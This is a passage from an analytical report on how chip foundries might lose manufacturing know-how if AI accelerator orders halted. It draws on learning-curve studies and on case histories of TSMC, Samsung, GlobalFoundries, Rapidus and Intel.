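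Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, found no forgetting in a plant that is closer to the chip industry in some ways. The plant was in a developing country, and an American company used it to assemble and test high-technology hardware components. The study covers 461 weeks between 2001 and 2011, five generations of the main product and thousands of customized versions. The estimated weekly retention rate is 1.001, with a standard error of 0.002.

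The estimate is consistent with some forgetting, because small weekly losses can add up. The bottom of its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.997, which would mean a loss of 14 percent a year, still far less than Lockheed's apparent loss of about 40 percent. A more serious problem is that the plant's weekly output grew more than sixteenfold, so new experience could have hidden the loss of older experience.

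The managers' accounts suggest that a plant can retain knowledge by building it into equipment and procedures. Engineers used what they had learned in production to redesign the testing equipment and procedures, so later workers benefited without having to learn the same lessons. Egelman and colleagues also found that experience helped with new generations of the main product, mostly in the first year after launch. They found no significant transfer between the main product family and the plant's other products, which differed from it in size, shape and use.

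By that standard, phone chips and AI processors made on the same node are closely related products, but their packages are less alike.

Egelman and colleagues reviewed earlier research on forgetting and listed studies of aircraft, ships, oil drilling, rocket launches and other subjects, but none of a chip factory. The rates in the following illustration therefore come from aircraft and ships.

### What these rates would mean for a foundry

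Suppose a foundry has produced at a steady rate for many years. Its output then falls to a fraction f of the old level and stays there. After t months, its unit cost is higher by a factor of

[f + (1 − f)dᵗ]^(−b)

The table uses 0.32 for b, which corresponds to a 20 percent learning rate. It compares Benkard's retention rate of 0.96 with 0.75, the lowest of the early estimates. An f of 0.7 is roughly what TSMC's 5-nanometer and newer lines would keep if only accelerator orders stopped. An f of 0.32 is the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from outside high-performance computing, and 0.1 is a rough guess for accelerator packaging and HBM stacking.

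| Output that continues | Monthly retention | Rise in unit cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.96 | 4% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 32% | 0.96 | 10% | 27% | 36% | 44% |
| 32% | 0.75 | 41% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 15% | 46% | 74% | 109% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 93% | 109% | 109% | 109% |

How far costs eventually rise depends on how much production continues and how steep the learning curve is, while the retention rate affects only how fast they rise. A foundry that kept at least two-thirds of its orders would face a moderate increase even at the worst published retention rate. If the whole increase came from lower yield, a fab in which 80 percent of chips work would eventually fall to 71 percent if it kept 70 percent of its orders, or to 56 percent if it kept 32 percent.

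These figures are illustrative, and several of their assumptions are doubtful. They use revenue shares in place of wafer counts, which overstates how much production practice would fall, because HPC customers buy the most expensive wafers. They also omit the cost of idle machines, which would make each chip more expensive even if nobody forgot anything.

The assumption of a long steady history matters most for young nodes. At a retention rate of 0.96, a node that has run at constant output for one year has about 10 months' worth of experience. Orders would have to fall by more than 60 percent before that experience began to shrink, though a smaller fall would still slow learning. After four years at constant output, a fall of about 15 percent would be enough. Forgetting therefore mainly threatens mature lines. It threatens packaging lines less than the table suggests, because most of their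 growth is recent.

The value of b may be too low, because it comes from studies that assumed no forgetting. Benkard's estimate of b for aircraft, which accounts for forgetting, is 0.63. With that value, costs would eventually rise by 25 percent instead of 12 percent if 70 percent of orders remained, and would roughly double if 32 percent remained.

The formula also gives implausible results when production stops completely. With the aircraft rate, unit cost on reopening would be 17 percent higher than before the closure after one year and 60 percent higher after three. With a retention rate of 0.75, it would be 27 times as high after three years. A company that hired a new team and gave it the old recipes would surely do better, so the early shipyard estimates are a poor guide to a long closure.

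### Would a fab forget more slowly than an aircraft factory?

Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry. He knew of evidence for it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all rely heavily on manual work, learn largely through individual workers and have high staff turnover. Like Hatch and Mowery, he credited learning in semiconductors mainly to engineers who keep adjusting the process. Many of their adjustments remain in recipes and machine settings after the engineers move on.

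Fab workers also get much more frequent practice. Workers on the L-1011 could spend four weeks on one assembly, and in the worst year they completed only four planes. A line that normally processes 30,000 wafers a month would still process about 320 a day if orders fell to 32 percent of normal, and each wafer would go through the same kinds of steps dozens of times. Operators and maintenance staff would hardly get out of practice at ordinary tasks, but an engineer who specialises in a fault that appears once in several years would.

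On the other hand, small mistakes do more damage in a fab. Lockheed's workers spent extra hours fixing mistakes on the L-1011, so lost skill made the plane more expensive but seldom ruined it. A fab can remove badly printed resist and try again, but it usually can't undo a bad etch. If each of a thousand steps ruined three chips in ten thousand instead of one, the share of chips that survive would fall from 90 to 74 percent.

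The engineers would at least find out quickly, and they would investigate a drop in yield from 80 to 71 percent long before the lower yield became normal. In a fab that keeps running, forgetting therefore seems likely to be slower than it was at Lockheed, mainly because the fab would have the data to detect a decline and the people to correct it. Egelman and colleagues' finding of no forgetting also supports this, but they expect their results to apply mainly to labour-intensive production of complex products. They suggest testing the results in automated factories and process industries, and a fab belongs to both categories.

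This reasoning does not apply to a fab that closes, because its instruments would record nothing and its engineers would find other work. The reasoning is also weaker for accelerator packaging and HBM stacking, where a halt could leave too few products for engineers to detect a problem.

Companies can influence how much they forget. Benkard suggests that avoiding layoffs may be worthwhile even when workers have too little to do, and that a company that must dismiss people could arrange to rehire them. Concentrating production also helps in his simulations. When the line builds 40 planes a year instead of 20, all of one model, average labour per plane falls by 13 percent because less experience fades between one plane and the next. Similarly, a foundry with two-thirds of its usual orders could keep some fabs full and close others. The teams in the open fabs would stay in full practice, but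 the foundry would need to move the best people out of the closed fabs before they left the company.

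## Chip downturns, exits and restarts

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from building aircraft and ships, but chipmakers have also gone through collapses in orders, sudden shutdowns and long absences from the leading edge. Companies rarely publish their yields, so these episodes don't give a forgetting rate for fabs, but they show how quickly production came back and what companies did with their engineers in the meantime.

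### TSMC in the financial crisis

TSMC's steepest fall in sales came during the financial crisis of 2008–09. The table combines figures from TSMC (2009), TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2010) and the company's calls with investors. At the time, TSMC counted its output in 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the wafers in its current figures.

| Quarter | Wafers shipped | Revenue (Taiwan dollars) | 40-nanometer share of wafer revenue |
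|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2008 | 2.20 million | 87.5 billion | none |
| Fourth of 2008 | 1.53 million | 64.6 billion | none |
| First of 2009 | 0.89 million | 39.5 billion | 1% |
| Second of 2009 | 1.97 million | 74.2 billion | just over 1% |
| Third of 2009 | 2.45 million | 89.9 billion | 4% |
| Fourth of 2009 | 2.43 million | 92.1 billion | 9% |

At the low point, TSMC was using less than 40 percent of its capacity, according to TSMC's *Q1 FY2009 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009). Output fell so far because every company in the supply chain was also running down its stock. Americans bought about 8 percent fewer electronics in the last quarter of 2008 than a year earlier, but foundries shipped 30–40 percent less. Orders returned just as abruptly once the stock was gone. Shipments more than doubled in the second quarter of 2009, and in October TSMC (2009) reported that its advanced lines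 had been full for two quarters.

TSMC's managers had cut costs quickly. They put staff on unpaid leave and reduced travel, the Taipei Times (2009) reported in early May. They also dismissed several hundred people on the basis of annual appraisals. The workforce shrank from 22,800 at the end of 2008 to about 22,000 two months later. Former employees protested, and at one point held a sit-in outside the apartment of Morris Chang, the company's founder and chairman. According to a later Taipei Times (2009) report, Chang told staff on 20 May that the company had misapplied its appraisals and would rehire the dismissed workers in June. He replaced Rick Tsai as chief executive three weeks after the announcement.

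By then orders had recovered, and the dismissed workers had been away for less than half a year, so their return is poor evidence about a long layoff, when people find other jobs. It does show how easily managers can misjudge a slump, since they dismissed people within weeks of its lowest point and needed them again within months.

TSMC protected its research better. It spent 21.6 billion Taiwan dollars on R&D in 2009, about the same as in 2008, although its sales fell by 11 percent. But R&D spending in the first half of 2009 was about 18 percent below the 2008 average, before rising 45 percent in the second half. Some of the first-half drop came from smaller profit-sharing payments to employees, but TSMC also told investors that it had spent less on 40-nanometer research in the first quarter.

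A slump of two or three quarters evidently did not stop TSMC from developing its next node. In the spring, with revenue still lower than a year earlier, Tsai said TSMC was hiring 30 percent more process researchers. Builders kept working on its newest fab throughout the slump. In August, TSMC (2009) announced working SRAM test chips on all three versions of its 28-nanometer process, which entered volume production in 2011 and became one of the company's most successful nodes.

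### Did the slump cause the 40-nanometer trouble?

TSMC's newest process had serious yield problems in the same months. Chang said that 40-nanometer yield had risen from 30 to 60 percent by the end of July (De Maesschalck, 2009, *TSMC claims 40nm yields have improved to 60 percent*). Because TSMC had just dismissed staff and cut research, one might suspect that the cuts caused the problems.

Mark Liu, the executive in charge of advanced technology, gave investors a different explanation in TSMC's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2009). The company had shrunk its features by one and a half generations in two years and made three big changes at once. It had started printing patterns through a film of water to sharpen them, put a new insulating material between the wires, and added silicon-germanium to the transistors to make them faster. The previous node had involved only one big change. Engineers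 had also found tiny defects that their earlier measurements had missed.

Liu had reason to prefer a technical explanation to one that blamed management, but the timing supports him, because TSMC must have chosen these materials and methods well before orders collapsed. Another possible cause is a change of leadership, which also came before the slump. According to TSMC (2009), Shang-Yi Chiang, who had led research on every node from 0.25 micron to 65 nanometers, left in 2006 to care for his father and returned only in September 2009.

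The slump may still have delayed the repair. The fab was processing fewer wafers in early 2009, and TSMC was spending less on the research needed to fix the process. At the end of April, Tsai said engineers had found the root cause and put all the fixes into production, but his statement proved too optimistic. Liu then assigned three research directors and their teams to the problem, and average yield roughly doubled in three months. Chang told investors that this help would have been "very hard to come by" if TSMC had not been expanding its research staff.

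The recovery caused another problem in the autumn. TSMC made 6,000 40-nanometer wafers in June and planned to make 30,000 in the third quarter, so it was adding machines at a speed that Chang called unprecedented. The new machines did not all produce quite the same results. This mismatch lowered TSMC's gross margin by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter, and Chang expected it to lower the fourth quarter's by 2 points. A foundry that rushed to add equipment after an AI chip halt could have the same problem even if its engineers had forgotten nothing.

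TSMC's margins also allow a rough test of the forgetting estimates. If the company had lost 4 percent of its experience each month, as Lockheed apparently did, the formula for forgetting implies that the slump would have raised unit cost by less than 4 percent. If it had lost 25 percent a month, as in the highest shipyard estimates, unit cost would have been 10–20 percent higher in the second quarter of 2009, which would have taken 5–11 percentage points off gross margin.

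TSMC calculates a standard gross margin, which is the margin it would earn with its fabs 85 percent full, so idle machines don't distort the figure. In July 2009, the company reported that this margin had barely changed from the previous quarter or the previous year, because lower costs had made up for lower prices. Savings elsewhere could have offset a 4 percent rise in unit costs from forgetting, but probably not a 20 percent rise. The episode is good evidence against very fast forgetting in a fab that keeps its engineers, but it was too short to show whether slow forgetting occurs.

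### Idle 7-nanometer lines in 2022–23

The next big slump was shallower and longer. TSMC's revenue fell 22 percent, from $20.2 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2023, and took another year to pass its old peak. People had bought many phones and PCs during the pandemic and then bought fewer, which left chip designers with too much stock.

The downturn affected the 7-nanometer node most. In the *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Wei blamed weak phone and PC sales and delayed customer product launches. TSMC doesn't publish utilization for individual nodes, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 7-nanometer utilization was about 83 percent at the end of 2022, below 70 percent in the first quarter of 2023 and below 60 percent in the second. Unnamed sources told DigiTimes that utilization at one large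 fab was below 50 percent by late 2022. TSMC's total revenue and the share from each node imply that its 7-nanometer revenue fell by more than a third in two quarters.

The slump in TSMC's 7-nanometer orders is the closest precedent for an AI chip halt at a leading foundry. One group of customers cut its orders for about a year, while orders from other customers and for other nodes continued. If accelerator orders stopped, TSMC's 5-nanometer and newer lines would keep roughly 70 percent of their work, which is more than the 7-nanometer lines apparently had at their lowest point.

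Those lines recovered slowly. Wei first expected demand to pick up in the second half of 2023, but in April of that year, in TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), he said that it would recover "but slowly", with wireless chips and other specialised products gradually filling the gap. In the third quarter of 2025 the node's revenue was about $4.6 billion, close to nine-tenths of the level three years earlier. Revenue is only an indirect sign of skill, because a foundry can sell more wafers at a poor yield or raise its prices. But customers were unlikely to bring new products to a process that had stopped working properly.

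On the October 2022 call, a JPMorgan analyst recalled that TSMC's 28-nanometer lines had been underused for a few years and asked whether the same would happen to 7-nanometer. Yet in April 2023 TSMC was expanding 28-nanometer production in China. An underused line can apparently keep its process usable for years, at least on a mature node inside a company that is busy elsewhere.

TSMC did not delay newer nodes to save money. Its 3-nanometer process entered production at the end of 2022, in the middle of the slump. That was two and a half years after 5-nanometer, a longer gap than usual, but TSMC had set the schedule before demand fell. TSMC could not make enough 3-nanometer wafers to meet demand, partly because equipment arrived late. In April 2023, Wei said the 2-nanometer node was on track for 2025, and production began in the last quarter of that year.

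TSMC cut spending on new capacity instead. It reduced its 2022 capital budget from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion, half because of weaker demand and half because of late equipment deliveries. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reported that TSMC had dropped a planned 7-nanometer line in the southern Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung. The site later became a 2-nanometer fab. TSMC still planned to hire more than 6,000 people in Taiwan in 2023, whereas in 2009 it had dismissed hundreds.

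AI contributed to the recovery, which limits what we can learn from this case about a pause. Wei noticed "incremental upside in AI-related demand" in April 2023, and over the following year AI orders helped lift TSMC's revenue above its previous peak. In an AI chip halt, TSMC would have to wait for another source of growth. The newest nodes were also in demand throughout the slump, so engineers from half-empty 7-nanometer lines could move to them, but a halt would hit those nodes hardest.

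### A fab that stopped completely

Fabs kept processing wafers during both slumps. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, however, stopped altogether on 16 February 2021, when a winter storm left the state short of electricity and officials ordered chip plants to shut down. The fab makes older chips, none near the leading edge.

In Austin, the utility gave Samsung some notice, which the company later said helped it recover sooner than expected. An unplanned stop can ruin whatever is inside the machines. When a fire cut power to Samsung's plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, for 30 minutes in 2018, the company had to discard every wafer on the lines, according to KED Global, a Korean business news site.

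Even so, the restart took weeks. Power and water were back by early March, but inspections and other preparations still held up production (Asia Economy, *Samsung's US Austin Factory Shutdown 'Prolonged'*). Samsung sent about 300 employees to help. In late March, yields were approaching their earlier level (Asia Economy, *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown*). The fab reached 90 percent of normal production on 31 March, about six weeks after it stopped. Kim (2021) reports that the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung up to 400 billion won (roughly $360 million).

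The delay came from the physical work of bringing machines back to a known condition, not from staff forgetting how to run the fab in six weeks. This gives a rough minimum for restarting a whole fab with its staff intact and expert help available. A fab that had been shut for two years would need at least as much physical work, and would also have to find its staff again. A foundry with too few orders therefore has a reason to keep each line it wants to preserve running at a low rate.

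### GlobalFoundries leaves the race

A company can also give up the leading edge by choice. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, announced on 27 August 2018 that it was putting its 7-nanometer process on hold indefinitely. It had developed most of the process and installed EUV scanners at its fab in Malta, New York.

The company's reasons were commercial. Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, argued that designing chips for each new node had become so expensive that most customers wanted to stay on existing nodes longer and few would buy the most advanced ones. GlobalFoundries would have had to spend billions of dollars on capacity for those few, then start paying for the next node. Its revenue in 2018 was about $6 billion, against TSMC's $34 billion, so the same research spending would have taken more than five times as large a share of its revenue.

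GlobalFoundries cut about 5 percent of its workforce, according to press reports at the time. It moved many of its 7-nanometer researchers to work on improved versions of its 14- and 12-nanometer processes and on specialised products such as radio chips. Gary Patton, who had led its research, joined Intel in 2019. No public record shows where most of the others went. Among its customers, AMD moved its 7-nanometer designs to TSMC, and IBM later had Samsung make its server processors.

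GlobalFoundries dropped its 7-nanometer process in 2018 and has not returned to the leading edge in the eight years since. It lost more than $1 billion that year, and in 2019 it agreed to sell two of its fabs. It could hardly keep paying a team to develop a process that it no longer expected enough customers to buy. Researchers who spend years on radio chips remain skilled engineers, but as a team they no longer have recent experience developing an advanced node.

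The industry as a whole lost little when GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometer chips, mainly a second source of knowledge that TSMC already had. TSMC was already making these chips in volume, and AMD's orders gave it more practice.

GlobalFoundries' exit gives some support to Kumar's argument about costs. The company dropped out because phone makers, who were buying advanced chips in large numbers, were buying them from other manufacturers. An AI chip halt would leave TSMC with far more revenue than GlobalFoundries had, but TSMC might also be unsure who would pay for the node after A14.

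### Rapidus and the price of coming back

Japan's chipmakers also chose to leave advanced logic manufacturing, and the 2009 slump hastened their exit. That July, Chang estimated that companies that made their own chips would close more than 20 fabs during the year, most of them small and old, and said TSMC was competing for the work. Fujitsu had already agreed to have TSMC make its 40-nanometer chips. Japanese companies kept making memory and camera sensors, but their production of processors and similar logic chips did not advance beyond about the 40-nanometer node.

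Rapidus, founded in August 2022 with money from the Japanese government and firms such as Toyota and Sony, is trying to go straight from there to 2 nanometers. It licensed the technology from IBM and aims to begin mass production in 2027.

IBM no longer manufactured chips itself. It had paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants in 2015, but had kept a research group in Albany, New York, which showed a 2-nanometer test chip in 2021. Researchers with a well-equipped laboratory and partners who use recent machines can therefore develop advanced transistors for years without a production fab of their own, though they can't learn in a laboratory how to make millions of good chips.

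To bring the process to Japan, Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to work beside IBM's researchers in Albany. Many of its early recruits were veterans who had begun their careers when Japan still made leading-edge chips. They knew how a fab works but had not worked with the newest transistors or EUV scanners. Rapidus had to train people in a laboratory where others already practised the process, because recipes and a licence were not enough.

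The company started building its fab in Hokkaido in 2023, received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and switched on a pilot line in April 2025. That July, less than three years after its founding, it announced that it had made 2-nanometer transistors there that worked electrically. This was quick, but a working transistor is a much earlier step than the working memory blocks TSMC already has on A14.

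Rapidus estimated that reaching mass production would cost about 5 trillion yen, or more than $30 billion. That is close to the low estimate for TSMC to develop and equip A14, though Rapidus is buying much of its technology from IBM and plans to make fewer wafers at first. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, with plans for more. Private investors had put in far less, which suggests they doubted that Rapidus would find customers.

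If Rapidus meets its target, restarting after a gap of roughly 15 years will have taken five years, from the company's founding to mass production. But Rapidus has depended on help from companies that never stopped. IBM supplied the process, ASML supplied the scanners, and other equipment makers brought experience from fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. If every leading foundry had been idle for a decade, a newcomer would have found much less to license and far fewer people to learn from.

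### Samsung with few customers

Samsung has stayed at the leading edge but has not filled its leading-edge fabs. In June 2022, it became the first company to begin production at 3 nanometers, about six months before TSMC. It used stacked-sheet transistors, which TSMC did not adopt until 2 nanometers. The first customer for Samsung's 3-nanometer process was a little-known designer of cryptocurrency-mining chips, and no major outside phone-chip designer followed.

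Samsung doesn't publish its yields. Korean newspapers have sometimes put its 3-nanometer yield for phone processors at 20 percent or lower, well below the usual estimates for TSMC, but these reports rely on unnamed sources and seldom agree. Samsung's own products are firmer evidence. Its phone division wanted to use a 3-nanometer Samsung processor in the Galaxy S25, launched in early 2025, but bought TSMC-made chips from Qualcomm for every model. The Samsung chip appeared in a folding phone that summer.

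The order of events suggests that problems with the process came first, although low orders could have caused the low yield by leaving engineers with too few wafers and designs to learn from. Samsung had a large customer with a demanding design in late 2021, when Qualcomm had its main phone processor made on Samsung's 4-nanometer process. Within months, amid reports of poor yields and complaints about heat, Qualcomm moved an improved version of the same chip to TSMC. Nvidia had used Samsung for its 2020 gaming processors but also chose TSMC for the next generation. Both customers left before Samsung had made any 3-nanometer chips for sale.

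Once they had gone, low volume probably made the problem harder to fix. A foundry with poor yield loses customers, learns more slowly without their wafers and then has less to offer the next customer. By cutting orders, an AI chip halt could start the same cycle at a foundry whose process worked well, though its engineers would have the advantage of knowing what good output looked like.

Samsung's recent progress suggests that a company can escape the cycle if it has enough money. Profits from memory chips have paid for years of foundry losses, and its phone division is a customer unlikely to disappear. A processor made with Samsung's 2-nanometer process went into some Galaxy S26 phones in early 2026, and press reports described yields rising over the preceding year. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its next AI chip in Texas. Yields therefore seem to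 have improved before the largest new orders reached the fab.

Samsung's case suggests that making phone chips can provide the practice needed to keep developing nodes, since Samsung has done so with little else to make on them. The quality of the result is less encouraging. TSMC would be in a stronger position after an AI chip halt than Samsung has been since 2022, because all the phone makers that buy from TSMC are together a much larger source of orders than Samsung's own phones.

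### Why some interruptions lasted

| Case | Size of the interruption | What happened to the team | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Complete stop | Stayed, with outside help | 90% of output in about six weeks |
| TSMC, 2008–09 | Wafer shipments down 59% on the year at the low point | Several hundred dismissed and soon rehired; R&D steady over the year | Full output two quarters after the low |
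| TSMC's 7-nanometer lines, 2022–23 | Perhaps 40–50% idle at worst | Company kept hiring | Most of the revenue back by 2025 |
| Samsung's 3-nanometer process | Few outside customers from 2022 | Kept, at a loss | Slow improvement over several years |
| GlobalFoundries, 2018 | Left the leading edge | Reassigned or departed | None after eight years |
| Japan's logic chipmakers | About 15 years without a new node | Dispersed | Rapidus aims for 2027, five years after its founding |

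The size of the fall in output or orders is a poor guide to how long the damage lasted. Austin's output fell to zero and came back within weeks, while GlobalFoundries lost its place at the leading edge without a sudden fall in orders. Recovery was quick where a company kept its engineers together and kept paying for the next node. The lasting losses followed decisions to stop work, and none of these companies forgot how to run a process that it was still using.

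Those decisions depended on what managers expected. TSMC hired researchers in 2009 because Tsai was confident that the company would come out of the recession stronger. In October 2022, Wei called the fall in 7-nanometer orders cyclical and said that demand would "pick up anyway". Caulfield expected no such recovery for his company's 7-nanometer process, so he broke up the team. An AI chip halt set to end after a year would leave TSMC's managers in roughly Wei's position. A halt that might last for decades would put them closer to Caulfield's, at least for the nodes and packaging lines that depend most on AI.

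These cases also overrepresent companies that were already strong. TSMC entered both slumps with plenty of cash, better technology than most rivals and varied customers, and it gained business from companies that gave up. A worldwide halt would reduce orders at TSMC, Samsung and the packaging companies at the same time. The 2008–09 crisis did that too, and the industry as a whole recovered within about two years, but the crisis lasted only a few quarters and reduced the number of weaker manufacturers.

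Fewer leading-edge manufacturers remain now. When GlobalFoundries stopped, AMD could go to TSMC, and when Japan wanted to return, it could send its engineers to Albany. If TSMC broke up its team for the node after A14 during a long halt, the best remaining sources of that knowledge would be Samsung, Intel and research laboratories such as IBM's, and Samsung and Intel might be cutting their own teams for the same reason. The laboratories would cost much less to keep open than a fab. They could preserve much of what engineers know about making a new transistor work, but very little of what they know about producing it on 30,000 wafers a month.

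## Intel's lost lead as evidence of fragility

A chipmaker can also lose its lead while it has plenty of customers, money and staff. In 2012 Intel was selling processors with upright-fin transistors, about three years before TSMC could make them in volume. By 2020 it had fallen behind TSMC and was considering having rivals make some of its best chips, even though its revenue had grown by 41 percent since 2015.

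### A decade of late processes

Intel originally planned to release 10-nanometer chips in 2015, two years after its 14-nanometer chips. (Companies label nodes differently, and Intel's 10-nanometer process packs circuits about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometer process.) Defects delayed the 14-nanometer chips, which didn't reach laptops until the end of 2014. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors to expect 10-nanometer products in the second half of 2017. In April 2018 he moved volume production to 2019 because yields were improving more slowly than Intel had expected. A few 10-nanometer laptop chips went on sale in China that spring with their graphics circuits switched off. 10-nanometer laptop processors arrived in quantity in the second half of 2019, and server processors followed in April 2021.

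The next process, 7-nanometer, was due in 2021. In July 2020 Intel announced that its yield was about twelve months behind the internal target because of a defect whose cause engineers had found. Krzanich's successor, Bob Swan, said Intel might use outside foundries as a fallback. Within days the company's chief engineering officer was set to leave.

Pat Gelsinger, who took over in 2021, kept the fabs but gave TSMC more work. In 2024 Intel launched laptop and desktop processors whose main parts came from TSMC's 3-nanometer lines. Gelsinger also promised five nodes in four years, ending with 18A, which would compete with TSMC's 2-nanometer node. That count was generous, because the first was an improved 10-nanometer process renamed Intel 7, and Intel dropped the fourth, 20A, before selling any products made with it.

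| Year | Intel's revenue | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $55.4 billion | Postpones 10-nanometer products to 2017 |
| 2016 | $59.4 billion | Announces 12,000 job cuts |
| 2018 | $70.8 billion | Postpones 10-nanometer volume production to 2019 |
| 2019 | $72.0 billion | Sells 10-nanometer laptop processors in quantity |
| 2020 | $77.9 billion | Postpones 7-nanometer |
| 2021 | $79.0 billion | Makes more 10-nanometer wafers than 14-nanometer ones |
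| 2023 | $54.2 billion | Sells its first 7-nanometer processors, under the name Intel 4 |
| 2025 | $52.9 billion | Begins volume production on 18A |

Intel had more orders than it could fill while its new process was failing. In 2018 and 2019 it couldn't make enough 14-nanometer processors, and it apologised to customers for late deliveries. The delay to the new process made the shortage worse, because new designs with more cores had to stay on the old node, and each one took up more of a wafer. Acquisitions added a few billion dollars to revenue, but most of Intel's revenue growth came from selling more processors, and more expensive ones.

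Intel was not short of money either. Its yearly R&D spending, which includes chip design, rose from $12.1 billion in 2015 to $13.6 billion in 2020. It also spent about $38 billion buying back its own shares between 2018 and 2020.

Throughout these years Intel ran its 14-nanometer lines at enormous volume and kept making their transistors faster. It was still very good at running an established node while it was failing to develop the next one. Because demand didn't fall until later, Intel's case shows that development know-how can fail without a fall in demand, but it can't show that a fall in demand would cause such a failure.

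### Why the defects were hard to trace

Intel wanted its 10-nanometer process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its 14-nanometer process, when the traditional increase was about twofold. Intel reasoned that because nodes were taking longer to develop, each had to achieve more. If density doubles every two years, a 2.7-fold increase takes nearly three years. But a bigger step is harder to finish, which lengthens development further. A foundry that launched nodes less often during a long AI chip halt might also be tempted to take bigger steps.

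The target required Intel to place its finest wires 36 nanometers apart, measured from centre to centre. The scanners it used could print lines no closer than about 80 nanometers in one exposure, so engineers had to multiply the lines afterwards. They printed lines 144 nanometers apart, coated them with a thin film, and etched the film until it remained only on the lines' sides. Removing the original lines left two thin ones for each, 72 nanometers apart. A second round produced lines 36 nanometers apart. Further exposures cut the lines wherever a wire had to end.

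If the film is slightly too thick in the first round, the final lines are unevenly spaced. Two wires may touch, or a gap may be too narrow for the metal to fill properly. The electrical test that reveals the fault can come weeks later. Krzanich told investors in April 2018 that some features needed four, five or six patterning steps.

If a chip has ten such layers and each patterning step spoils half a percent of the chips, 95 percent survive with one step per layer, but only 78 percent survive with five.

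Intel changed several other things at the same time:

- It replaced copper with cobalt in the two lowest wiring layers. Cobalt lasts longer in very thin wires, but engineers had far less experience of filling and polishing it.
- It moved the electrical contact for a transistor's gate from beside the transistor to directly above it. This saves space but needs an etch that removes one insulating material without damaging the one next to it.
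- It removed one of the two dummy gates that had separated neighbouring circuits, which left less room for error at the edges.

A dead connection might therefore come from uneven lines, a misplaced cut, a gap in the cobalt or a bad etch around the contact. Engineers could not easily reverse one change to see whether the fault disappeared, because the changes depended on one another. The new contacts would not fit the old layout, and wider wire spacing would have meant redesigning the chips. Four changes, each present or absent, also give 16 combinations, each needing its own months-long test.

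Gelsinger later counted Intel's early decision against EUV scanners among its mistakes. EUV would have replaced many of the repeated exposures, and in 2012 Intel had invested about $4 billion in ASML and its research to speed EUV's development. But EUV was not ready for mass production in 2015 or 2016, when Intel expected to need it. TSMC also launched its 7-nanometer node without EUV, in 2018, and reached a similar density. It needed only one round of doubling for its finest wires because it kept them 40 nanometers apart. The lack of EUV was therefore a serious problem mainly when combined with Intel's density target.

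Intel has never published a full account of its defects, but its later choices suggest what its engineers blamed. For its 7-nanometer process, Intel went back to doubling density. It then redesigned it to use more than twice as much EUV and replaced the cobalt wires with copper wires clad in cobalt.

Intel's 10-nanometer delay contributed to its 7-nanometer delay. Gelsinger explained in 2021 that Intel had designed the 7-nanometer process to use little EUV because the technology was immature, and that this made the process more complicated. While the 10-nanometer problems held up the 7-nanometer process, EUV matured and the design became outdated.

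### Layoffs, departures and management

Intel's job cuts came too late to be the original cause of its lost lead, though many accounts blame them. The company announced in April 2016 that it would cut 12,000 jobs, or 11 percent of its staff. Krzanich had announced the 10-nanometer delay nine months earlier, and engineers had chosen the density target and materials before that.

The cuts may still have slowed the repair. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that about 2,300 people dismissed in May 2016 had a median age of 49, seven years above the median for those who stayed. This supports the claim that Intel lost experience, but no public figures show how many of those dismissed worked on new processes. The layoff explanation is more plausible for 7-nanometer, which Intel was developing in those years, but nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the cuts from the design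 problem that Gelsinger described.

Senior departures are a weak explanation for the same reason. Bill Holt, who ran technology development and manufacturing, retired in 2016, and Mark Bohr, for decades one of Intel's leading process engineers, retired in 2019. Both were still there when Intel designed the 10-nanometer process. The departure of Sanjay Natarajan, who had led 14-nanometer development, fits the dates better. He left for the equipment maker Applied Materials around 2015, but one departure can hardly explain a delay of several years in an organization of thousands.

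The evidence for management error is stronger. Swan said in 2019 that Intel had set a more aggressive goal just as progress was getting harder. He and Gelsinger had some incentive to criticise decisions they had inherited, but Krzanich had blamed the density target and repeated patterning while he was still chief executive. Managers also tied each processor design closely to one process. When the 10-nanometer process was late, they couldn't quickly move the designs made for it to 14-nanometer, and Intel sold variations on its 2015 desktop design until 2021.

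Later cuts also make it hard to argue that layoffs alone ruin a process. In July 2025 Intel was cutting about half its management layers and aiming for 75,000 employees, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). State filings show that the cuts included development engineers and equipment technicians in Oregon, where Intel develops its processes. Intel (2026) reported 82,300 employees in June 2026, down from 101,400 a year earlier, with only about 3,000 of the drop due to the sale of a majority stake in its subsidiary Altera. 18A's yield improved a great deal over the same period. This shows that total headcount is a poor measure of process skill, but it doesn't prove the cuts were harmless, because any damage to later nodes could take years to appear.

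### Did Intel need phone orders?

The best reply is that Intel did lack demand in the market that mattered most, phone processors. It turned down the chance to make the first iPhone's processor, lost billions of dollars trying to sell its own phone chips, and gave up on them in 2016. TSMC made most of the world's advanced phone processors. On this view, Intel was falling further behind TSMC in manufacturing practice even while it earned record revenue.

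A comparison of silicon area casts doubt on the simplest form of this argument. Around 2016 Intel supplied well over 200 million PC processors a year, most with an area a little over 1 square centimetre. Apple sold slightly more than 200 million iPhones a year, with processors of about the same size. Intel also made millions of server processors, some several times larger. TSMC had other phone customers, but Intel was still one of the two or three largest producers of leading-edge silicon when its 10-nanometer process went wrong.

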